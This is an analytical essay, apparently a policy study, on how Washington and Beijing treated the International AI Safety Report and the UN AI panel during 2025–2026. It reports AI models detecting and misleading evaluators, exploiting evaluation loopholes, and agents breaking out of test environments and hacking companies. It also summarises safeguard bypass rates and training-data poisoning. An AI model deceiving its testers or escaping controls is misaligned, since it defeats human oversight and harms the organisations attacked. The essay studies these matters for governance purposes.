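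In the plan, the White House told the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in international bodies to argue for the American approach, which requires staying in those bodies. Keeping a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel was consistent with that instruction.

The United States kept a nominee among Bengio's advisers for at least part of 2025. When the British government updated its list of those advisers on 4 July, the American nominee was Abby Warren, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for artificial intelligence and technology, who had replaced Khan.

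Someone in the American government seems to have put Warren's name forward, or at least agreed to it, by early July. The names for Kenya, the OECD and the United Arab Emirates had also changed since January, and Australia and the Philippines were listed as "awaiting nomination". If the United States had stopped answering after Khan left, it would probably have been listed that way too.

It is hard to tell how much that person's decision meant. The list does not give the date of the nomination or show whether the White House knew about it. Departments often fill seats on international panels routinely, and a deputy general counsel could have taken this one without any discussion of the Report's merits. Warren held a legal post, although CAISI, in the same department, had staff whose job was to test models. The government would probably have chosen one of them if it mainly wanted to improve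 the science, but it could reasonably have sent a lawyer if it wanted to know early whether the text might encourage foreign regulation.

Five months after Vance's speech and the refusal to sign in Paris, the United States still had a seat on the panel, with the right to see drafts and comment on them. This suggests that Washington had not rejected the Report outright in 2025. Until the 2026 edition, the American position was much like the Chinese one, with a nominee on the panel and no mention of the Report in the main policy documents.

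### Congress and the states

The documents discussed so far come almost entirely from the White House and the Commerce Department. They don't show how much Congress, its advisory commission on China, NIST's technical staff and the states, which all choose their own evidence, drew on the Report. The Congressional Research Service noted in June 2025 that Congress had not passed a law giving the federal government broad power to regulate AI. That left states such as California and New York with both the freedom and a reason to look for their own evidence.

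Some citations of the Report would be more official than others. A witness who quotes it at a congressional hearing does so as an individual, and the committee only hears the testimony. Lawmakers can borrow its definition of general-purpose AI without accepting any of its claims about risk. If a state used one of its findings to justify a duty on developers, that would be fully official use, and it would affect many of the world's leading AI companies, which are based in California. But states do not conduct arms control or negotiate with Beijing for the United States, and American diplomats could still use different evidence.

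## The second report and the American refusal to sign, February 2026

The United States still had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025, when planning for the second edition ended. Bengio's team then published two short updates containing many of the edition's findings. The edition came out on 3 February 2026, and the United States declined to endorse it.

### Findings of the updates and the 2026 edition

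Bengio's first key update, in October 2025, explained a change in how AI was improving. Developers used to improve models mainly by making them larger. By 2025 much of the progress came from a later stage of training, which rewards a model for correct solutions, and from giving models more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. In early 2024, models could answer less than 5 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 problems written by experts in over 100 subjects. By August 2025 the best could answer about 26 percent.

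The update also measured software tasks by how long they take a person. Within a year, the length of tasks that leading systems could finish in half of their attempts had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. The 2026 edition gives a lower figure, about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier, because it covers tasks that an AI system can complete reliably.

The findings on weapons come mostly from the companies' own tests. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. That is weaker than showing that the models would help. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hinder novices.

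The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Criminals and state-associated groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The report's wording on models that behave differently under test became firmer between October and February. The October update described a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Bengio said at the time that the models' written reasoning showed this was not a coincidence. But the 2026 edition states that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control.

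Bengio's second key update, in November, dealt with safeguards. Developers increasingly use several at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Each is still fairly easy to defeat:

- Skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time.
- As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave when it received a particular prompt.
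- Researchers could restore harmful knowledge that developers had removed from an open-weight model by retraining it on fewer than 100 examples.

The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. This matters for China in particular, since its companies release so many open-weight models.

Most of this would not have surprised the Commerce Department, whose centre, CAISI, was responsible for testing models for such risks. The finding about tests should have particularly interested CAISI, because a model that recognises an evaluation can make a government's tests misleading too.

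### What it means to sign

When the second report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign it, though he said the American government had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and as of early December 2026 the United States does not seem to have publicly explained its decision.

The story therefore depends on Bengio's word, but it is consistent with the list of nominating countries, which does not include the United States. The list introduces the countries with "including", so it could have omitted one that preferred not to appear. The abstract that Bengio and colleagues posted three weeks later removes most of that doubt, because it gives the number of nominating countries as 29, the same number as on the list.

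The two key updates, in October and late November, had both described a panel from 30 countries. This suggests that the United States dropped out between 25 November and 3 February, which would fit Bengio's account of comments followed by a refusal. The evidence is not strong, because the British list of Bengio's advisers from July also gave the number as 30 when two countries had not yet named anyone. The updates may have repeated the number of countries invited.

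It is less clear what there was to sign. Bengio's panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, and the published summary of its rules mentions no vote, approval or signature. A country that "signed" would not have accepted any obligation or even agreed that the findings were true.

The American refusal to sign most likely means that Washington would not let the text name the United States and its nominee, who would have appeared as an author. The version posted in February lists 92 authors, including all 32 panel members but not Abby Warren, the Commerce Department lawyer who held the American seat in July. Of the five steps, the United States took the second, commenting on drafts, and refused the third.

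The published list matters more in the press than it does in the rules. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), calls the edition "backed by" a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. A year earlier, the Associated Press had gone further and named the United States as a backer. An administration that wanted to avoid another such headline had a reason to stay off the list, whatever it thought of the science.

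The refusal had little effect on the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed it, and people at American institutions still wrote much of it. China's government, by contrast, is on the list, but very few of the contributors are Chinese.

### A change of staff

One possible explanation is that the American seat fell vacant. Saif Khan, the first nominee, belonged to the Biden administration, and governments often forget about minor international appointments when people leave.

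This doesn't fit what is known about the successor. According to *Abby Warren*, her official biography from the U.S. Department of Commerce, Warren oversees legal and policy issues related to AI for the department. She came from the Senate's commerce committee, where she was chief counsel for oversight and investigations, and had earlier worked on the Senate teams for the Supreme Court nominations of Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Her career suggests that the Trump administration chose her itself rather than keeping her on from Biden's.

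France and Ireland changed their representatives between July and February, and both countries are still on the list. If Warren had left or lost interest, the department could likewise have sent someone else. And a government without a representative could hardly have sent comments and then refused to sign.

Staffing might still explain *how* the decision came about. Nothing public shows who made it. It could have been someone in the White House, or just as easily a departmental lawyer who saw no benefit in clearing the name for publication.

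### An objection to the content

The administration may instead have disliked the edition's contents, some of which would have been awkward for it. Bengio and colleagues report no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A year earlier, Vance had said in Paris that AI would never replace human beings. Bengio and colleagues also warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, at a time when the White House was encouraging companies to release more of them.

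But these statements are cautious, and a government that disliked a finding had a milder option under the rules, which was to have its nominee ask for a footnote. Washington left altogether, which suggests that it objected to the whole exercise more than to particular sentences. A footnote would have required it to stay on the panel, though, and it may have wanted to avoid that.

The change of scope is also evidence against the explanation that the United States refused to sign because it objected to particular subjects. The 2026 edition had dropped bias and the environment, the subjects most at odds with White House policy, so an official who objected only to those should have found it easier to sign than the first edition. It would have been worse for an official who thought that governments talked too much about AI risks, since it covered very little else.

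The American comments on the drafts would probably settle the matter, but neither Washington nor the secretariat has published them.

### The Delhi summit

The best evidence about what American officials thought in early 2026 comes from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held two weeks after the edition came out. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists Jacob Helberg from the State Department and William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. So the department that had supplied both nominees was represented at a summit where Bengio presented the findings.

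Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, did not mention the Report. He said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" held back competition and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He complained that too many international forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", citing the UN's new dialogue on AI governance as his example. He advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

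The last remark comes closest to a reason for not signing, since a study that binds nobody and recommends nothing could well look purely symbolic to Kratsios. His complaint about speculative risks fits the Report less well. It might apply to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues say current systems are not capable enough to cause, but hardly to cyberattacks that were already happening. He may not have been thinking of the Report at all, since he spent most of his speech offering to sell American AI to the countries attending.

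The speech and the refusal to support a British-run report appear to fit a general American withdrawal from international bodies. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, a few weeks before the refusal.

Washington still endorsed the summit's closing declaration, as did China, Fortune (2026) reported. By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had joined, and three more followed within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, contrasts the American endorsement with the refusal to sign in Paris a year earlier and suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary. It also notes that CAISI was still convening an international network of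 AI safety institutes. The administration had kept its seat on Bengio's panel well into 2025.

So whether a text is binding can't have decided the matter. The Report binds governments even less than the declaration, which at least contains shared aspirations. The two differ more in subject. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, deals with access to computing, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. It has a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", which favours voluntary measures led by industry, but the word "safety" does not occur in it.

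The United States also had more reason to sign the declaration than to join Bengio's list. Kratsios had come to Delhi to promote a programme of AI exports, and rejecting the host's declaration would have been a poor start, whereas staying off the list offended nobody whose cooperation Washington needed that month.

The record best supports the view that the administration withdrew selectively, avoiding international projects mainly about the risks of AI but remaining willing to join others if they were voluntary and useful to it. This is an inference from a few public acts. It would be wrong if, for example, the American comments turned out to contain a detailed scientific objection that Bengio had rejected.

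The declaration does not mention the Report either, but Washington was probably not the only cause. India's technology minister had written a foreword to the 2026 edition, yet his government's declaration still left it out. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to European delegations on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text and also omits the Report, so nobody removed it in the last days of negotiation. That draft was already a revision, however, and an earlier version may have been different. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found that the voluntary commitments announced at the summit did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on risks. India had wanted a summit about spreading the benefits of AI, and the Report did not suit that purpose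 very well.

### A podcast in Washington and a Chinese newspaper

China's government stayed on the list. It could easily have used the American refusal to present itself as the more responsible power, but it did not.

On 10 February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an hour-long discussion of the new edition. The fullest Chinese coverage of the edition in its first weeks was an article about this event in the state newspaper China Daily, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. Xu (2026) called the event a seminar and one of the first detailed public examinations of the text.

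CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) announces a podcast episode with three speakers: Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS; Stephen Clare, one of the Report's two lead writers; and Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who wrote the section on technical safeguards. The CSIS calendar describes the event as a webcast, whereas it marks another event that day as also open in person. No American or Chinese official appears on the programme. Some may have watched online, but there is no public list of viewers. The event shows that policy specialists in Washington were interested in the Report, but not that the administration was.

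Xu reported the discussion favourably and emphasised China's part in it. The article lists China among the countries that supported or nominated the experts, and cites the 2026 edition's figure that China produced 24.2 percent of notable AI models in 2024. It also highlights two Chinese measures that the edition describes, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. With these details, a state newspaper could present a foreign assessment as recognition of Chinese policy.

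Xu's article includes some inconvenient points. It quotes the warning that open-weight models cannot be recalled and that users can remove their safeguards more easily, as well as Casper's view that the main difficulties with open models lie in managing and governing the risks, not only in technical problems. Those warnings apply directly to the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot models that the article praises for catching up with closed ones. This is perhaps a slightly better sign than Fu Ying's compliments in Paris, since she had disputed this point with Bengio. But China Daily's English edition is for foreign readers, so the article is weak evidence of what officials read at home.

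Xu quotes no Chinese official and doesn't mention the American refusal, although it had been public for eleven days. Liu and Yuan, two research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, don't mention it either in their notice of 24 February, which linked to a longer piece on WeChat. They respectfully introduce the edition as a successor to the first and ask whether the world has become safer in the past year. Junior university researchers can write such a notice without anyone endorsing the Report, so it shows only that the subject was unobjectionable.

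No serving Chinese official is known to have commented on the 2026 edition in these weeks, and there were few occasions to do so. Perrigo describes China as "all but absent" from the Delhi summit, which coincided with the Chinese New Year and was hosted by a strategic rival. Beijing still endorsed the declaration, so it could take a position on AI from a distance when it wanted to. It also had the UN Panel to promote. The panel's members began their term on 12 February. Two of them were Chinese and two American, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

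## The UN panel, the AI incidents and the US–China talks, July to December 2026

On 12 February 2026, nine days after the 2026 edition of the Report came out without an American nominee, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of the UN Panel. China voted for the appointments and the United States against. Bengio now co-chairs the UN Panel and chairs the Report, so Chinese and American officials can get similar science from either the UN or a body that Britain hosts. They had more reason to want this science during the summer, when AI agents broke out of several companies' tests. In September the two governments held their first official talks on AI under Trump.

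### The vote on the UN Panel

The General Assembly had created the UN Panel by a resolution of 26 August 2025, as Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington explains. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings where governments discuss policy. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), both ideas came from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which the Report was originally meant to inform. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write a report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

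The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the UN Panel and lost it by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly filled two posts on another UN body that afternoon without a vote, one of them with an American. The UN's account doesn't list the countries in favour of the Panel, but Newsday reported that they included China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia.

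The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to return to its core missions and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything and had not yet published any findings, so her objection was mainly to the UN doing this work at all. Washington had refused to sign the Report before the vote, but the same distrust of international bodies may explain both decisions.

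China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and expertise, as a "core issue". Beijing was therefore supporting an assessment that it hoped would have different priorities from the Report, which concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI.

The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, and Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Neither is among the four people who have filled all of mainland China's places in the Report. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, who works on computational linguistics. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize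 winner.

Counting members by nationality understates the American presence on the UN panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists an American university or company as the workplace of at least seven people, including members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Only Wang has a Chinese workplace listed, since Song's entry names no employer. Wang and Song make up 5 percent of the panel's authors, compared with mainland China's 3 percent of the writers of the Report's 2026 edition. If Beijing prefers the UN panel, the number of Chinese scientists on it can hardly be the main reason. It matters more that China and nearly every other government voted to create the panel.

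### The preliminary report of July

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

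Much of the technical content would be familiar to a reader of the Report. The panel warned that models may recognise when they are being tested, may deceive their evaluators, and may have been trained on public test questions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, pick out two figures relevant to the US–China rivalry. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The length of software task that an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind.

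Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Bengio has now applied this rule in both bodies.

The UN panel's scope is much wider than the Report's. One of its seven subject areas covers health, education and agriculture, and another covers culture, personal autonomy and child safety. Its mandate does not cover military AI. The members had only a few months between their first meeting and publication, and they listed the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons among the subjects on which evidence is still limited. An official preparing for talks about dangerous uses of AI would probably get more from the Report's 2026 edition, which covers fewer subjects and gives each more space.

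On 8 July Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, that the preliminary report did not establish the UN panel's independence. The panel is not known to have replied publicly.

Some concern is justified. Researchers at Fudan University note that the donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Several members work for companies whose products the panel assesses, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Ukraine objected in February to the Russian member, who manages AI work at a state-owned bank. Britain's representative said then that the panel should agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

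The Report is open to similar complaints, but companies only review its text, and Britain published the rules a year before the first full edition. The Fudan researchers thought it reasonable for rich countries to fund the UN Panel, as long as poorer ones got a real share in running the work.

### Which assessment officials cite

Five texts from the second half of 2026, or just before it, show what each side was willing to name. The two American texts, both summarised by Tanner and colleagues, are Trump's executive order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June, and a speech by an official from his science office at the Geneva dialogue in July. The three Chinese texts include Xi Jinping's speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a survey of AI governance by Zhang (张, 2026), *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, carried by the state news agency Xinhua. The third is a long essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026)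 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally.

| Text | Names the Report? | Names the UN Panel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2 June | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary |
| US remarks in Geneva, July | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary |
| Xinhua survey, 15 July | No | Yes, twice |
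| Xi's speech in Shanghai, 17 July | Not in the passages *Qiushi* quotes | Not in the passages *Qiushi* quotes |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November | No | No |

Zhang cites the UN Panel as saying that deploying AI quickly and without controls carries great risks, and that the world needs good governance to gain the benefits. The citation lends UN authority to views Beijing already held. Zhang omits the panel's more awkward findings about deception and testing. The examples of specific dangers come from the news, including Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds unknown flaws in common software.

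Those findings did reach Xinhua's foreign readers. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), an English-language news item, quotes Bengio's warning about "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and reports his view that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm. It identifies him only as the UN Panel's co-chair. Chinese media can evidently report Bengio's views without mentioning the British-backed project he also leads.

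A preference for the UN is a weaker explanation for the *Qiushi* essay. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Both of Bengio's assessments would have supported at least part of this, but Qing Yuan gives no source for it. An aversion to foreign sources can't be the reason, because the essay credits the World Bank for figures on how few countries own most large models. A theory journal may not require scientific references for a political argument, or the writer may have drawn on internal briefings.

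In the essay, Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN, and says the resulting distrust has held up joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A shared assessment of loss of control over AI would come late in that sequence, whoever wrote it.

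Xi made four points in Shanghai. One was that countries should become more aware of risks and keep AI safe and controllable. The other three concerned open innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance. The full speech may mention a scientific assessment, but Qing Yuan, who had good reason to quote the parts on risk, does not quote any mention of one.

One account suggests that the Report has had a deeper influence in China. On 23 July Brookings held a discussion on the summer's summits under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from "the international safety reports", which are the Report's three categories, appear in Chinese AI law and are driving further work on tracking risks. If this is right, Chinese regulators have used the Report's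 risk categories without naming it. But the summary identifies neither the speakers nor the law, and regulators could have arrived at such broad categories independently. The claim is a better lead than the general resemblance between the Report and China's Framework 2.0, and someone who reads Chinese law could check it fairly quickly.

### American orders and remarks

The June executive order created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead, while NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, only advises. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and that its connection to CAISI's evaluations is unclear.

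A government with early access to the models and a classified process for judging them has little need for a public survey whose coverage of research ended months earlier. The order also shows how far the administration had moved since February, when Kratsios complained about "speculative risks". By July it had even held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. American officials had come to take some of the Report's subjects seriously, but their evidence came from the models and their developers.

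The White House sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in its science office, to Geneva, where she emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The United States had voted against the UN Panel but was represented, at a low level, when the Panel's co-chairs presented their findings. It apparently did not comment on them.

The clearest American use of the Report was in California, which doesn't negotiate with Beijing. Tanner and colleagues write that the public reporting provisions of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, draw on the Report and on a study the state commissioned. Developers have to report incidents in four categories of risk. This is a fairly full official use, because a government relied on the Report to impose a duty on companies, including several of the world's leading ones. It would be useful to know which passages the drafters used, since borrowing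 a definition is less of a commitment than accepting a finding.

### The summer's incidents

In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the number of agents at 700. Dylan Welch reports in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that Anthropic later found its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the limits of safety tests. Welch also links to an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests.

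In February, the Report's 2026 edition said that models increasingly exploited loopholes in evaluations, and the summer's events largely confirmed this. It also said that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. An agent that leaves a test and attacks another company's computers has not permanently escaped human control, and in each of these cases people were able to find out what had happened. Still, an official who read the second finding in August would have wanted to know whether Bengio and his colleagues stood by it.

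The Report's short key updates would have suited a response, but none on the incidents seems to have appeared. The UN Panel responded in September with a statement that the incident at Hugging Face had exposed weaknesses in how developers isolate, monitor and train increasingly autonomous systems, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). Two months is fast for an international scientific body, but a government has to decide what to do in the first few days.

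The incidents also gave Washington and Beijing a common problem. Moonshot's model had misbehaved in much the same way as the American ones, so Chinese officials could not treat runaway agents as a purely American failure. Welch still thought expectations for the coming summit should be low. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development at the frontier, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Trump rejected the idea because he thought whoever won the AI race would win everything.

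### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

The two leaders first agreed to the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in September.

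Relations worsened before the talks began. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their output, a practice known as distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

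Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Xinhua mentioned only that the two had discussed AI-related issues. The talks did not cover American export controls on advanced chips, which matter a great deal to Beijing, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

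In a slightly different account of the meeting, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their existing mechanism for trade consultations, in a round that also covered tariffs and new councils on trade and investment (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Economic officials led the talks on both sides.

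Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments then announced an agreement in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions:

- They would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next round in November.
- They would set up a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents.

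The main difference is the name. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese government's text uses only "AI". This is probably harmless, since each side knows what the other means. The word "incident" could cause more trouble, because neither government said whether it covers only cross-border attacks or also an agent that escapes a test and does damage in its own country.

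Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS, the centre that Fu Ying leads, told Lim and Kok that this could become the first mechanism between the two countries designed for an AI crisis. He thinks it requires the countries only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He suggested that the two countries name points of contact, agree on how to classify incidents and set emergency procedures.

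There are good reasons to doubt that the channel will work as intended. In 1999, after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the companies were not part of the arrangement, though they would usually be the first to know of an incident. On 9 October, a new White House task force tried to fix the American half of that problem by saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

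Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting on 18 and 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that, on the eve of that meeting, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

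### The evidence behind the talks

No public source shows what technical evidence the negotiators used. In the published accounts of the talks from May to mid-November, no official names the Report, the UN Panel or any other scientific assessment. The announcements don't mention scientists in either delegation, and neither government is known to have asked a group of experts to prepare for the talks, as the two blocs did in 1958.

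The Report may still have played a part, since an adviser to Bessent or He could have used it in a briefing paper. But nothing the two sides agreed in September required it. To set up a telephone line, two governments only need to accept that something could go wrong, and after July neither needed a scientific survey to know that. The American side also had its own information from the companies' incident reports and the intelligence behind the accusations about distillation.

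The exchange of testing practices would be more demanding. If American officials explained how they check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, their Chinese counterparts would have to judge whether the check was sound, and both would face the problem that models can detect when they are being tested. The Report and the UN Panel have both set out the evidence on this. Chinese institutions were also looking for partners. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. As of mid-November, Bessent had said only that he expected the exchange to happen.

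### Britain's access to American models

In the same week as the Washington summit, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The institute houses much of the Report's secretariat. The administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, that the American government should go first "because they're American companies".

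The companies did not object. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. It adds that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

The request lasted about two weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article published in The Straits Times, called this a softer stance on international safety work. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the reasons for the reversal are unknown. British pressure may have worked, or American officials may have finished the review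 they wanted to do first.

No account of the dispute mentions the Report, and the dispute probably had no effect on the text. The writers rely on published research, and the secretariat does not need unreleased models to organise their drafts. But the institute's testers and the secretariat's staff have the same employer, and an administration wary of letting the testers see its companies' models had little reason to lend its name to a project run by the secretariat. The dispute might even have made the Report look slightly more neutral to officials in Beijing, since it showed that the Report's British hosts did not simply work for Washington.

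## Whether the report could serve both governments in a crisis

Washington and Beijing did not publicly rely on any scientific assessment in their 2026 talks on AI, but they might in a crisis. If an AI system did serious damage in both countries, officials would have days or weeks to agree on basic facts, and a survey that people on both sides had already read would be quicker to use than one they still had to commission. The 1958 Conference of Experts is a useful comparison because rival governments opened talks based on its findings.

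### Comparison with 1958

| Feature | Conference of Experts, 1958 | The Report, 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the authors? | The governments on each side | Bengio, as Chair |
| Did rivals draft together? | Yes, and both delegations agreed on one text | Barely: one of the 33 writers worked in mainland China, and none wrote for a government |
| How narrow was the question? | Very: could a network detect secret nuclear tests? | Broad: what can general-purpose AI do, what are the risks, and what reduces them? |
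| Did the two sides share data? | Some, but each hid how well its own detection system worked | No, the writers used published research |
| Were negotiators waiting? | Yes, talks opened ten weeks later | No, talks began more than seven months later, on other business |
| What happens to new data? | The Soviet Union refused to reopen the findings | The writers can revise the findings without any government's consent |

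The experts of 1958 mattered because governments had sent them. Once Soviet scientists had agreed to a network of 160 to 170 posts, the Soviet government could hardly deny that a treaty might include foreign observers and equipment. But a few months later, that agreement also let the Soviet negotiator insist that nobody could reopen findings that new data had contradicted. Bengio, by contrast, can correct a figure in the next update without asking anyone, but governments are free to ignore it.

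The narrow question also helped, because diplomats could turn the experts' answer into treaty clauses setting the number of posts, the distance between them and the number of staff at each. Nobody could do that with the 2026 edition, which covers risks from fraud to biological weapons. It is more like a briefing that a minister reads before deciding what the talks should be about.

Eisenhower had also tied the 1958 study to a test ban, so everyone knew what its findings would be used for. In 2026 American officials wanted a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, which might have created a similar audience for the report. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), they hoped for at least one round of dedicated AI talks before Xi's visit in September. After many delays, the two sides instead added AI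 to a meeting about trade and other issues.

### What officials would already have

Some people on both sides know the Report well. Yi Zeng has been on the panel for every edition, and according to Bengio, the American government commented on drafts of the second edition before declining to sign it. Someone who has debated a passage can quickly explain it to a minister.

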